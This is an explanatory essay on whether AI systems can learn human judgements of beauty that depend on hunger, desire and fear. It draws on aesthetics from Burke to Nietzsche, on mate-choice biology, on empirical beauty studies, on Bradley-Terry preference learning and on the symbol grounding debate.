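# Can AI Systems Learn Human Aesthetic Values That Depend on Bodily Drives?

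## The question and the terms it uses

People find some faces, meals, landscapes and pieces of music beautiful and others ugly, and this seems to be partly because they have bodies and so feel hunger, desire and fear. AI systems have none of these states, but they now judge many of the same things. People use them to rate portraits, pick the best photograph from a set and steer image generators towards pictures that viewers will like. The systems learn these judgments from people's ratings, choices and writing.

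In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) gave photographs of 102 faces to four commercial vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. The models put the faces in much the same order as human raters had, though none of the models has any sexual desire. Two people who accept all the study's results could still disagree about whether the models have learned what people value in a face, because they could mean different things by "learned" and "value".

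### Beauty, drives and feelings

Aesthetic value here means what a person finds beautiful, attractive or moving, or the opposite, as shown by their judgements, feelings and choices. Psychologists use the term this way. Philosophers usually also ask what makes such value worth anything. The prevailing answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), is aesthetic hedonism, the view that beautiful things have value because experiencing them gives pleasure. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley added that the experience must be correct and complete, since people sometimes overrate things. A table of ratings does not show which raters met that condition, so researchers can test an AI system only against aesthetic value in the psychologist's sense.

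A bodily drive is a motivational state tied to the body's needs or to reproduction, such as hunger, sexual desire, fear or disgust. Psychologists once used the word more narrowly. In Clark Hull's drive reduction theory, which *Motivation States for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* summarises, drives arise from innate needs for water, food, air and sexual activity, and unmet needs produce a tension that pushes a person to act. The theory does not explain well why people climb mountains. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes how psychologists largely replaced it with the view that things in the world attract people, and do so more strongly when the body is in the right state, as a drink does when someone is thirsty. He also distinguishes "wanting" a reward from "liking" it, two brain processes that can occur separately. This distinction matters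 for beauty because a thing can please people without drawing them towards it.

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as a heartbeat or a feeling in the stomach. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* uses the term a little more broadly to include the regulation that follows, and says that interoceptive signals help provide motivational drives. Researchers often describe feelings using two coordinates, valence (from displeasure to pleasure) and arousal (from sleepy to alert), which *There is no happiness in positive affect* sets out. Terror and delight are both high in arousal but lie at opposite ends of valence.

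### What it means for a taste to depend on a drive

The dependence may be historical, meaning that the drive explains why the preference evolved. Grandas and colleagues report that researchers commonly explain the appeal of youthful faces this way. On this account, youth goes with fertility, so a preference for it would have helped people choose mates. This explanation does not imply anything about what happens in a viewer's body today. Biologists who study animals distinguish why a preference evolved from what triggers it in the body. For example, a female bird may choose a male for his song both because females with that preference had more vigorous offspring and because the song has just raised her hormone levels.

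The hormones are a case of causal dependence, in which the drive operates in each judgement, so that changing the drive changes the judgement. Berridge describes experiments that show this for thirst. Experimenters showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured more, drank more and would pay more for the drink after happy faces, and did less of all three after angry faces. The faces had this effect only on people who were already thirsty. These experiments measured how much people wanted a drink, which is different from finding it beautiful, but the same test works for beauty. An experimenter can change a person's hunger or desire, show them the same picture again and check whether their rating changes.

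Constitutive dependence means that the value consists in the felt response. Philosophers call a property response-dependent when a thing has it because of how people respond. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, begins with redness, which on this view an apple has because people experience it as red in normal conditions, and moves in small steps to deliciousness and then to beauty. One version of the theory holds that a painting is beautiful if it tends to give pleasure under normal conditions. Another holds that it is beautiful if pleasure would be a fitting response, which allows that many normal people might be wrong about it. King thinks the second version handles such mistakes better, though it leaves "fitting" unexplained. She also lists objections to basing beauty on pleasure at all. Some good art is painful, and a person can sensibly call something beautiful while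 saying she doesn't like it.

None of this involves the body unless a drive produces or influences the response. Kant held that pleasure in the beautiful is disinterested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that the judgement produces no desire to do anything in particular. A Kantian could accept that beauty consists in a felt response but deny that hunger or lust has any part in it. We need evidence as well as philosophy to determine how far human beauty depends on drives, in any of these senses.

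The kind of dependence makes a large difference to what a machine would have to learn. If the dependence is only historical, the drive has left a pattern in people's judgements, and a system can predict those judgements from the pattern alone. If it is causal, the judgements change with the state of the body, so the system also needs data on that state or some sign of it. It is less clear what constitutive dependence requires. A system might sort the faces that move people from the faces that don't, just as an instrument can sort red apples from green ones without experiencing red. But it would still lack the response that, on this view, constitutes the value.

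### What it would mean to learn a taste

In a weak sense, a system has learned a taste when it predicts people's judgements of familiar kinds of item. Predicting them is harder in new conditions, such as with an unfamiliar kind of picture, a different group of people, or the same people in a different bodily state. Someone who asks whether a machine has learned human values may instead be asking whether it cares about the same things people do. For that, those things must at least function as its goals, so that it acts to bring them about or protect them when nobody has asked it for a prediction.

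A system can predict people's aesthetic ratings in familiar cases and do nothing more. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) took neural networks that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. They fitted a simple linear formula to predict people's average rating of a picture from a network's internal activity, and tested it on each picture after fitting it to the others. For beauty, in a set of 900 photographs, the predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.75 on average across the networks, where 1 would be perfect. The networks only classify objects and the formula only outputs a number, so nothing in the system has beautiful things as a goal. The system also cannot follow changes in the raters, because its only input is the photograph. If they came back after a day without food and scored every picture of a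 meal higher, its predictions for those pictures would not change.

People can also judge a face attractive without desiring it. In *Beautiful faces have variable reward value* (abstract reprinted in the *Discover* column ncbi rofl), young heterosexual men rated both beautiful men and beautiful women as attractive, but made the effort of pressing keys only to see the women. *Consequences of Beauty* also found that heterosexual men rated attractive male faces above less attractive ones. An accurate rating of a face is therefore weak evidence of desire for it, even in someone who has desires, and a machine's lack of desire does not prove that its ratings are wrong.

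### How taste becomes training data

Preference data are records of people's judgements, such as a score for a picture, a ranking of several pictures, or a choice between two. Choices between two items are especially common because, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, people often find it far easier to choose than to give calibrated scores. Engineers use these data to train a reward model, which gives any item a score meant to predict human preference. It is called a reward model because engineers then train another system to earn high scores from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth. People make these judgements under instructions, within a culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable people may disagree.

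Getting from choices to scores takes a formula, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a paper by Zermelo in 1929 and a formal treatment by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two pictures, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1 higher than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice, so it is 0.31 if the chosen picture scored 1 point higher than the other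 and 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower.

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two pictures' scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the choices show how far apart two pictures' scores are, but not how good either picture is. Someone who adores all the pictures in a set and someone who can barely stand any of them could make identical choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility, and notes that the model does not claim that human values are literally a single number. Preferences may also run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and Fang and colleagues explain that no set of scores can reproduce such preferences. A hundred pictures make 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the formula has only 99 free numbers to account for them all.

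A more serious limit for tastes that rest on drives is that the formula uses only people's choices, not the causes of those choices. Pukdee and colleagues show that comparison data encode the probability that people prefer one item to another in a given context, whatever process produced the choices. If 73 people in 100 pick a photograph of a cake over one of a salad, the fitted gap is 1, whether they chose it out of appetite, because they preferred its composition, or because they guessed that the experimenter liked cake.

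A single fitted gap can mislead when the cause of the choices varies between raters. Suppose that half the raters are hungry and choose the cake 88% of the time, while the other half have just eaten and choose it 58% of the time. The pooled record again shows 73%. The fitted gap of 1 describes neither group, and a model that uses it will underestimate how often hungry people choose the cake by 15 percentage points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse a similar problem in language models. In their example, medical experts ask different questions from other users and also prefer different answers, so a model trained on everyone's choices can treat a fact about the person as a fact about the answer. Researchers can adjust for such a fact if they know it, which for hunger would mean recording when each rater last ate.

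### Measuring agreement, and its ceiling

Rank agreement means putting items in the same order as people do. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and near 0 for no relation. Absolute agreement means giving items the same scores as people do. Researchers can measure it with a form of the intraclass correlation that falls when one judge scores everything higher than another. If people give three photographs 2, 3 and 4 and a model gives them 5, 6 and 7, the rank agreement is perfect, but each of the model's scores is three points higher than people's.

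In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked language models to rate the beauty of 347 images on a nine-point scale. The models' average rose almost exactly in step with the human average but was about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher. This offset doesn't matter when choosing the best of twenty holiday photographs, but it does when judging whether a photograph is any good. A reward model trained only on pairwise choices can't help with that second judgment, because its scores have no fixed zero.

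People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict their ratings. Conwell and colleagues use two measures of agreement. First, they correlate each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's and treat the mean correlation, with some caveats, as a ceiling of shared taste. Shared taste is the part of a person's ratings that agrees with other people's, while private taste is the part that is consistent but particular to that person. Second, they split the raters randomly into two halves and correlate the halves' average ratings, correcting for the smaller size of each half. The result is the noise ceiling, which measures how well the group's average would repeat with new raters, so no model should be expected to predict the average much better than that.

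The two can differ widely. For beauty ratings of 562 images, the first was 0.46 and the second was 0.86. Individual tastes mostly cancel out when researchers average over many people, so the average is stable even though individuals differ widely from it. A model can therefore approach the noise ceiling and still predict any one person's taste poorly. Abe and colleagues found that, on average, two people's ratings of the same image differed more than a person's rating and a model's did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a cautious guess near the middle of human opinion would also do well on that comparison, since two people can easily fall on opposite sides of it.

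## How far human beauty rests on bodily drives

Philosophers connected beauty with appetite and fear long before Darwin. In *A Philosophical Enquiry into the Origin of our Ideas* (1757), Edmund Burke divided nearly all powerful feelings into two groups, self-preservation and society. The passions of self-preservation concern pain and danger, and Burke called things sublime when they excite ideas of either. Danger is simply terrible up close, but at a distance it can produce what he called delight, a feeling unlike ordinary pleasure, which people also have when they escape a real threat.

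Burke places beauty under society, which for him includes sex as well as ordinary company. He thought animals feel only lust and show little choice among mates of their own species. Humans, in his view, share the appetite but need something to settle their choice on a particular person. He reasoned that this had to be a quality the senses could register quickly, and he identified it as beauty.

Sex is therefore part of Burke's explanation of why beauty matters to people, but he didn't think they feel desire whenever they find something beautiful. In *Of Beauty*, later in the same book, he separates the love that beauty causes from lust, which pushes people to possess things. He observes that a man may strongly desire a woman of no remarkable beauty, while the greatest beauty in other men or in animals causes love but no desire. On this account, the sublime depends causally on something close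 to fear, which operates each time a person finds a thing sublime. Beauty's dependence on sex is closer to a historical one, though Burke credited Providence with the design. He admitted that he couldn't see what purpose it served for people to find other animals beautiful.

### Kant's separation of beauty from appetite

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant praised Burke's psychological observations as rich material for the study of human nature. But he thought that such observations could only explain how people do judge, and that calling something beautiful also makes a claim about how other people ought to judge it.

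Kant's argument starts from what he calls interest, the satisfaction we take in a thing's existence, which always involves desire. In the book's opening sections, also available separately as *On the Aesthetic Taste*, he imagines someone asking him whether a palace is beautiful. He could answer that he dislikes things made only to be stared at, that rulers waste the sweat of the people on such things, or that on a desert island he wouldn't bother to wish for a palace if he had a comfortable hut. These replies may all be true, but they don't answer the question, which is whether merely looking at the palace pleases him.

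Kant contrasts this pleasure with pleasure in the pleasant, or "the agreeable" in other translations, which is whatever gratifies the senses, such as food and wine. Such pleasure makes a person want more things of the same sort. Hunger is his clearest case. People with a healthy appetite enjoy anything edible, so their enjoyment is no evidence of taste. An observer can tell which of them have taste only after they have eaten enough.

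Someone who enjoys Canary wine will readily agree that it is pleasant only to him, since he knows the enjoyment depends on his own senses. Kant thought it laughable to say likewise that a house or a poem is beautiful "for me", because a person who calls it beautiful expects everyone to agree and finds fault with those who don't. He would have no right to expect this if his pleasure came from a private appetite. Kant concludes that the pleasure must come from something all people share, and proposes the free play of imagination and understanding, the two capacities people need to know anything. In free play they work in harmony without settling on a definite concept of the object.

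Kant wrote that beauty concerns only beings who are both animal and rational, and that beauty and sublimity "would not be found in us at all if we were pure intelligences". His account therefore gives less support than one might expect to the idea that a bodiless mind could appreciate beauty. He was also willing to grant Epicurus that all gratification may ultimately be bodily. On his view, a creature must be able to feel pleasure to find things beautiful, but it doesn't have to be hungry, lustful or afraid.

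Kant also knew that charm and emotion get into people's actual judgements of beauty, and he called a taste that requires them barbaric. He was describing what a judgement must be like to deserve everyone's agreement, so drives could influence every rating that psychologists collect without contradicting him. If an experimenter showed that hungry people find a painting of peaches more beautiful than well-fed people do, Kant could reply that the hungry people weren't making a pure judgement of taste.

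*The Concept of Interest and Kant's Distinction* (Rind, 2010) contains the best objection to the argument itself. Kant says that the agreeable involves interest because an agreeable thing excites desire for more of its kind. But someone who has had enough of a dish may still find it agreeable and want no more. When desire does arise, it follows the pleasure, whereas Kant needs the pleasure to depend on an earlier interest. Kant also defines interest as belonging to the will, and a person can desire a thing without willing it, so desire alone does not establish an interest. Rind concludes that interest cannot distinguish beauty from bodily pleasure.

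Rind offers a repair that doesn't need it. Sensation compels the pleasure people take in agreeable things, and reason compels their approval of good ones, but neither compels pleasure in beauty, which depends on what a person makes of the object. He grants that this doesn't yet prove the pleasure is free, because something else might determine it. A drive is an obvious candidate, since it might shape what someone makes of a face or a landscape without her noticing.

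In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Nietzsche disputed Kant's definition of beauty as what pleases without interest. He complained that Kant considered beauty only from the spectator's side, and without much experience as a spectator. He contrasted Kant with the novelist Stendhal, who called beauty a promise of happiness, and he laughed at people who claim to look at nude statues without interest. His better argument is about Arthur Schopenhauer, who adopted Kant's definition and valued beauty because it gave him a rest from desire, especially sexual desire. Nietzsche pointed out that a man escaping from torture has the strongest possible interest in escaping. Schopenhauer's calm in front of a beautiful thing met a need, even if it felt to him like freedom from need.

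Nietzsche then proposes that sexual feeling persists in the aesthetic state but changes form, so that the person no longer experiences it as sexual. If he is right, a viewer's honest report that she feels no desire is weak evidence that desire is absent. But the proposal is hard to check, because it allows for desire that nobody can feel, and his main evidence is the temperament of one philosopher. The evidence favours Burke and Kant on a narrower point. The young heterosexual men who rated beautiful male faces as attractive, but wouldn't press keys to see them, judged beauty while showing little sign of wanting anything.

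In *Aesthetic Embodiment*, Berleant (2004) argues against disinterest in a different way. He thinks philosophers arrived at the idea by treating painting as the typical art, and painting encourages people to stand back and contemplate. If dance is the model, appreciation looks like something the whole body does, in the audience as well as on stage. This is a constitutive claim, but it is mainly about having a body rather than bodily drives. Berleant discusses the body's movement, posture and cultural habits, and mentions the erotic associations of movement only in passing, so a creature with limbs and a posture but no appetites might satisfy his account.

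### What mate choice explains

Charles Darwin argued that male birds evolved ornaments because females chose the displaying males that pleased or excited them most. Over many generations, this choice changed the males' appearance, much as breeders shape domestic birds to their own taste. In the *Origin of Species*, he wrote that butterflies and other animals had become beautiful "for beauty's sake", meaning that females had preferred the more beautiful males, not that the beauty was for human delight. He inferred that a similar taste for colours and musical sounds is widespread among animals, but thought that in cultivated people the sense of beauty is far more complex and mixes with intellectual ideas.

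Biologists still disagree about why the preferences exist. Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Darwin Versus Wallace*, trace one answer to Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace held that traits become attractive because they reliably indicate vigour. On this view, a peahen who picks a male with a splendid train has healthier chicks, so natural selection favours peahens who like splendid trains. The editorial *A 150 years' celebration of Darwin's book on human evolution* summarises Petrie's research on peacocks, which treats the train as an indirect signal of genetic benefits. Evolutionary psychologists usually explain human attractiveness in the same way.

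The ornithologist Richard Prum has revived Darwin's answer, in *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds*, and elsewhere. He argues that ornaments and preferences evolve together, and that an ornament need not signal anything useful. His starting point is a mathematical model by Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick in which natural selection does not act on the preference directly. Females who like long tails mate with long-tailed males, and their offspring tend to inherit genes for both the tail and the liking. The two sets of genes become correlated, so whatever lengthens tails also strengthens the preference. In Lande's version,

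change in average preference = (B/G) × change in average ornament

where G is the genetic variance of the ornament and B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference. If B/G is 0.4, an increase of 10 units in the ornament carries the preference up by 4, even though a stronger preference does nothing for a female's health or for the survival of her chicks. The population can come to rest at many different combinations of ornament and preference, and chance may decide which one it reaches.

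Prum treats this as a null model, the explanation biologists should keep until they have evidence that a particular ornament signals quality. Davis and Arnocky think it could help explain the mixed evidence on whether attractive traits in people correlate with the qualities they supposedly signal. That evidence doesn't establish Prum's view, however, because medicine and a steady food supply may have weakened a link that held when the preferences evolved.

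Both sides explain attraction to mates by mating, so they agree that this kind of beauty depends on a drive. They disagree about whether attractive features signal health and fertility, which affects how an observer without the drive could learn what people find attractive. If the features do signal these things, the observer could work out some human preferences from medical facts. If Prum is right, the preferences could easily have been different, and the observer could learn them only by watching what people choose. AI systems already learn taste from people's choices, so Prum's view would pose little difficulty for them.

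Prum extends the idea beyond mate choice to flowers and fruit, whose appearance evolved alongside the senses of the animals that pollinate plants or spread their seeds. It is much harder to see how mate choice could explain why people like a mountain or a chord.

### Tests with pictures, landscapes and chords

For beauty in general, psychologists have mostly tested a looser claim, that finding something beautiful goes with a certain kind of feeling. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) asked 757 people online to rate how strongly they felt beauty from photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. Each person rated 225 of the 900 photographs on a scale from 1 to 7. They left beauty undefined because most definitions mention pleasure, which would have given the hypothesis away. They then compared each photograph's average beauty rating with ratings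 of pleasure and arousal that other researchers had collected from a different group.

Beauty correlated with pleasure at 0.75 and with arousal at only 0.16. Pleasure accounted for about 57% of the variation in beauty between pictures, and arousal for about 2%. The weak correlation with arousal is some evidence against a simple drive theory, because lust and fear are both highly arousing. If beauty usually came from one or the other, the more beautiful pictures should have been noticeably more arousing. However, only 67 of the 900 pictures had any erotic potential, so a correlation across the whole set could easily miss an effect confined to those.

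These correlations also describe pictures better than they describe individual people. When Brielmann and Pelli had people rate pictures repeatedly, personal taste explained 58% of the variance in the ratings and shared taste only 19%. A system that feels no pleasure can still predict average beauty ratings, even though beauty and pleasure are strongly linked. The object-recognition networks that Conwell and colleagues tested predicted these averages about as well as pleasure ratings do in the correlations above.

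Some pictures were exceptions, scoring high for beauty but low for pleasure. A photograph of a tornado averaged 5.66 for beauty and 2.70 for pleasure, while one of fireworks averaged 5.67 for beauty and 5.95 for pleasure. The tornado is close to what Burke meant by the sublime, because it is deadly but the viewers saw it from safety, on a computer screen. Brielmann and Pelli found no pictures that were very pleasant but not beautiful.

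They also measured anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, with a questionnaire about everyday pleasures such as the smell of cut grass. None of the most anhedonic participants gave an average beauty rating above the overall median, while half of the other participants did. This fits the view that intense beauty requires intense pleasure, but the correlation between anhedonia and beauty ratings was only about −0.3, even for pictures that people normally find beautiful. People who report little enjoyment on a questionnaire may also just tend to avoid giving high scores.

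Drug experiments are better evidence of cause. In studies that Brielmann and Pelli review, researchers altered the activity of opioid receptors in the brain and so reduced the pleasure people took in faces, sweet tastes, erotic pictures and music. The pleasures of food, sex and art apparently depend on some of the same brain chemistry, but that doesn't mean that enjoying music depends on hunger or lust.

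Brain imaging also leaves it uncertain whether beauty depends on bodily drives. Steven Brown and colleagues (2011) pooled 93 imaging studies in which people responded to appealing sights, sounds, tastes or smells. The most consistent overlap across the four senses was in the right anterior insula, a region also involved in interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. They proposed that this kind of appraisal evolved for things that matter to survival, such as food, and that people later applied it to art. But the insula is active in many tasks, so its activity when someone looks at a painting is weak evidence of anything like appetite.

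According to the savanna hypothesis, people today should like scenes that resemble East African grassland with scattered trees, because human ancestors lived there for a long time and could find food and see danger coming. John Balling and John Falk (1982) showed slides of savanna, desert, rainforest and two kinds of temperate forest to Americans ranging from eight-year-olds to people in their seventies, and asked how much they would like to live in or visit each place. Eight-year-olds preferred savanna, but from the mid-teens onwards people liked the temperate forests just as much. Balling and Falk took this as a sign of an innate preference that experience gradually masks. However, American children also know parks and playing fields, which look rather like savanna, so their preference may come from familiarity.

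Later tests conflict. Falk and Balling (2010) found a preference for savanna among Nigerians from the rainforest belt, while Ke-Tsung Han (2007) found that students put grassland near the bottom of six landscape types. Even firm support for the savanna hypothesis would only explain where the taste came from. These tests can't show whether it depends on a current need for food or shelter, because the people looking at the slides had no such need and no test varied this.

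The preference for consonant chords over dissonant ones seems to come largely from the music people grow up with, although many theorists had assumed it was innate. Josh McDermott and colleagues (2016) played both kinds to the Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon and have had little exposure to Western music. The Tsimane' could hear the difference but found the two equally pleasant. Bolivians in towns and cities preferred consonance, and Americans preferred it more strongly. The Tsimane' did react much as Americans did to familiar sounds and to acoustic roughness, the harsh beating quality of some sounds, so the dislike of roughness may be older and more general.

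### Which kinds of beauty depend on drives, and how

Beauty's historical dependence on bodily drives is best established for faces and bodies, where Wallace's followers and Prum both begin their explanations with mating. This does not settle whether desire also influences each judgement. Landscape preferences may also depend historically on the need for food and safety, but the evidence is divided. There is little sign that the preference for consonance depends on any drive.

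Food is the clearest causal case, since appetite changes how much people enjoy eating. Kant took this for granted but denied that such enjoyment had anything to do with beauty. The sublime may be another causal case, if a tornado on a screen has to be a little frightening to impress people. The ratings don't settle this, because viewers who found the picture unpleasant may not have been frightened by it. The study also didn't vary viewers' fear to test whether it affected their beauty ratings.

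The evidence for constitutive dependence concerns only pleasure, and it is incomplete, because viewers found the tornado beautiful but did not enjoy it much. If beauty is a kind of pleasure, a person who had never felt hunger, lust or fear could still find a chord beautiful, as long as she could enjoy it.

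## What can be known about a sense or a drive one lacks

John Locke doubted that people who lack a sense or a drive could learn much about it by hearing from people who have it. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he told of a studious blind man who had puzzled over colours with the help of books and friends, and who announced that he finally understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought words could never give anyone a simple idea, such as the idea of a colour, unless the senses had supplied it first.

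The blind man was partly right, because scarlet stands out among colours rather as a trumpet stands out among instruments. He had learned how scarlet relates to other things without learning how it looks. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson made a similar distinction using an imaginary scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson argued that she would learn something new when she first saw red. Some philosophers reply that she would gain only an ability, such as being able to imagine red, and Jackson later gave up the argument.

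A language model that learns about hunger from people's writing is a little like Mary, but it may be worse off. Mary's colour words refer to colours, even though she has never seen any, whereas researchers disagree about whether a language model's word "hunger" refers to anything.

### Whether words can get their meaning from other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He had in mind programs that store symbols, such as words, and combine them by rules that depend on their shape. A programmer who finds "horse" in such a program's memory will think of a horse, but so will someone who reads the word in a book, and the book doesn't understand it.

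Harnad compares the program to a person who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters she looks up leads only to more strings. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages from texts alone, but they already had a first language and experience of the world.

Harnad's own solution starts from the senses. A creature needs internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sense organs, which let it tell one horse from another. It also has to learn which features separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. It can then attach the name "horse" to those features and combine the name with others. In Harnad's example, someone who knows horses and stripes can recognise a zebra from a description alone. Description can therefore teach a great deal, as long as it ultimately relies on words the learner has connected to experience.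 Harnad's *Language writ large*, from 2025, still describes language models as completely lacking this connection and suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints inherent in human language at scale.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's problem to language models. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Text contains only the expressions, so a system trained only on text is missing the intentions, and they argue that more text can't supply them.

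Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in his place. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult she has built and asks for his experience with it, the octopus can offer only vague praise. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no idea what to say. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model of the time, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

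The prediction about behaviour turned out to be wrong. Language models soon gave plausible answers to questions about things like coconut catapults. This removes the main practical reason for accepting the claim about meaning, which was that a system without meaning could be detected from its answers. It doesn't refute the claim, since an octopus with enough messages to study might also give good advice without knowing what a coconut is.

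The argument also applies only to systems that learn from text alone. In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a system has studied a lot of text and, separately, many unlabelled photographs. Someone then shows it a picture, tells it that Kim said "What a cute dog!" and asks which part of the picture is cute. They think the system could not answer, because nothing in its training connected the words to the photographs. But they accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with pictures, so their argument does not cover a system that learns from pictures and people's ratings of them.

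### The reply from causes and training history

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a language model can be connected to the world through other people. The title refers to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that these models compute with instead of symbols. They point out that researchers use "grounding" in several senses. Harnad's solution connects words to sensory and motor representations, which they call sensorimotor grounding. But this only connects one representation to another, and leaves unexplained what connects the sensory representation to the world. They think the original problem is about referential grounding, which is whatever makes a representation about a particular thing.

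The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a system's internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have been selected for carrying that information, which gives it the function of doing so. The second condition makes error possible, because a state that has a function can fail to perform it. For example, cells in the visual system that evolved to detect edges misrepresent what is there if they respond when no edge is present. Smoke can't misrepresent fire because it has no such function.

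Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet both conditions. People write about things they have seen and handled, so a model trained on their writing gets information about those things second-hand. Most people know about enriched uranium in much the same way, and can talk and think about it without ever having been near any. The history of selection comes from a later stage of training, in which people rank a model's answers for truthfulness and other qualities, and engineers adjust the model to produce answers that would rank higher. This favours internal states that help the model get facts right.

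They also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose millions of people had brain implants that recorded everything they sensed and every movement they made, and engineers trained a model to predict how the recordings continue. The model would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want, but like a language model, it would be learning from people's contact with the world rather than its own. If the recordings included signals from the stomach, the model could presumably predict when a person would start to feel hungry and what she would reach for, but predicting this would not make the model hungry.

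Hunger is a harder example than uranium, because how hunger feels is an important fact about hunger. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model's internal state can be about hunger, and the model can get facts about hunger right or wrong. This is the kind of knowledge Mary has of red before she sees it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that the models understand anything or have minds.

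What their account implies for taste is also unclear. Raters can check an answer's truthfulness against the facts, but when people choose the more beautiful of two pictures, engineers can usually compare the choice only with other people's choices. A reward model trained on these choices will keep whatever internal states help it predict them. Those states may represent beauty, or they may represent people's approval, which also has other causes. If beauty consists in people's responses, beauty and approval are closer but still distinct. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's representations don't match human concepts at all, because its training was so unlike a human life.

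A reader of that post, Wolfgang Stegemann, objected that a thermometer's state is also correlated with temperature, yet nobody thinks a thermometer understands temperature. This is true but doesn't count against the paper, which is about reference, not understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

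Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a position between the two sides. They think that language models get around the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. They describe two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. A person consults written sources and interprets them, and can also go and look. A model processes the question, and a person interprets its output. For a given situation h, they count the model's answer as sound if

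P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every claim in the answer is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable sources. By this standard a model could be entirely sound about how hunger changes people's taste in food, provided that people had written enough about it. Anything it said beyond that would count as a hallucination, even if it happened to be true.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether text connects a system to the things people write about. Bender and Koller hold that it does not. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that it does, because those things are among the causes of the text. Floridi and colleagues accept that a model has no direct access to the world, but deny that it needs any to be useful. None of them claims that reading about a feeling produces the feeling. A system that only has to predict people's judgements may not need to have the feeling,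 and researchers can measure how much such a system can learn from text.

### What language models learn about the senses

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) proposes comparing the concepts of a text-only model with those of a system that has grounding. If researchers can't measure any difference, they have little reason to think that grounding matters for the question at hand.

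Colour was an early test, because it has a structure that text might preserve. Orange looks more like red than green does, and people may use the words for similar colours in similar ways. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how language models represented colour words with the positions of those colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. Although the models had trained only on text, their arrangement of colours matched the perceptual one significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes that computers use to display them, and it could then produce reasonable codes for other colour names.

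A matching structure doesn't settle what the words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that finding some mapping between two sets of things is trivial. A system might also have all the distances between colours right but the arrangement rotated, with its "red" where people have green. Text saying that blood is red and grass is green usually prevents this, but it only connects colour words to other words.

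Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) looked beyond colour, asking language models to rate about 4,442 words on the same scales that people had used in two surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or arousing a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, including interoception, or through actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or mouth. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on the non-sensory scales, less on the sensory ones and least on the motor ones. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people's ratings on the scales related to vision.

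Valence and arousal were among the scales on which the models did best, which matters for learning taste because ratings of beauty follow valence closely. A model can apparently learn from text that people find the word "sunset" pleasant, even if it does worse at estimating how much people associate a word with their hands or their sense of smell. But these are ratings of words, so they don't show that a model can tell a beautiful sunset from a dull one.

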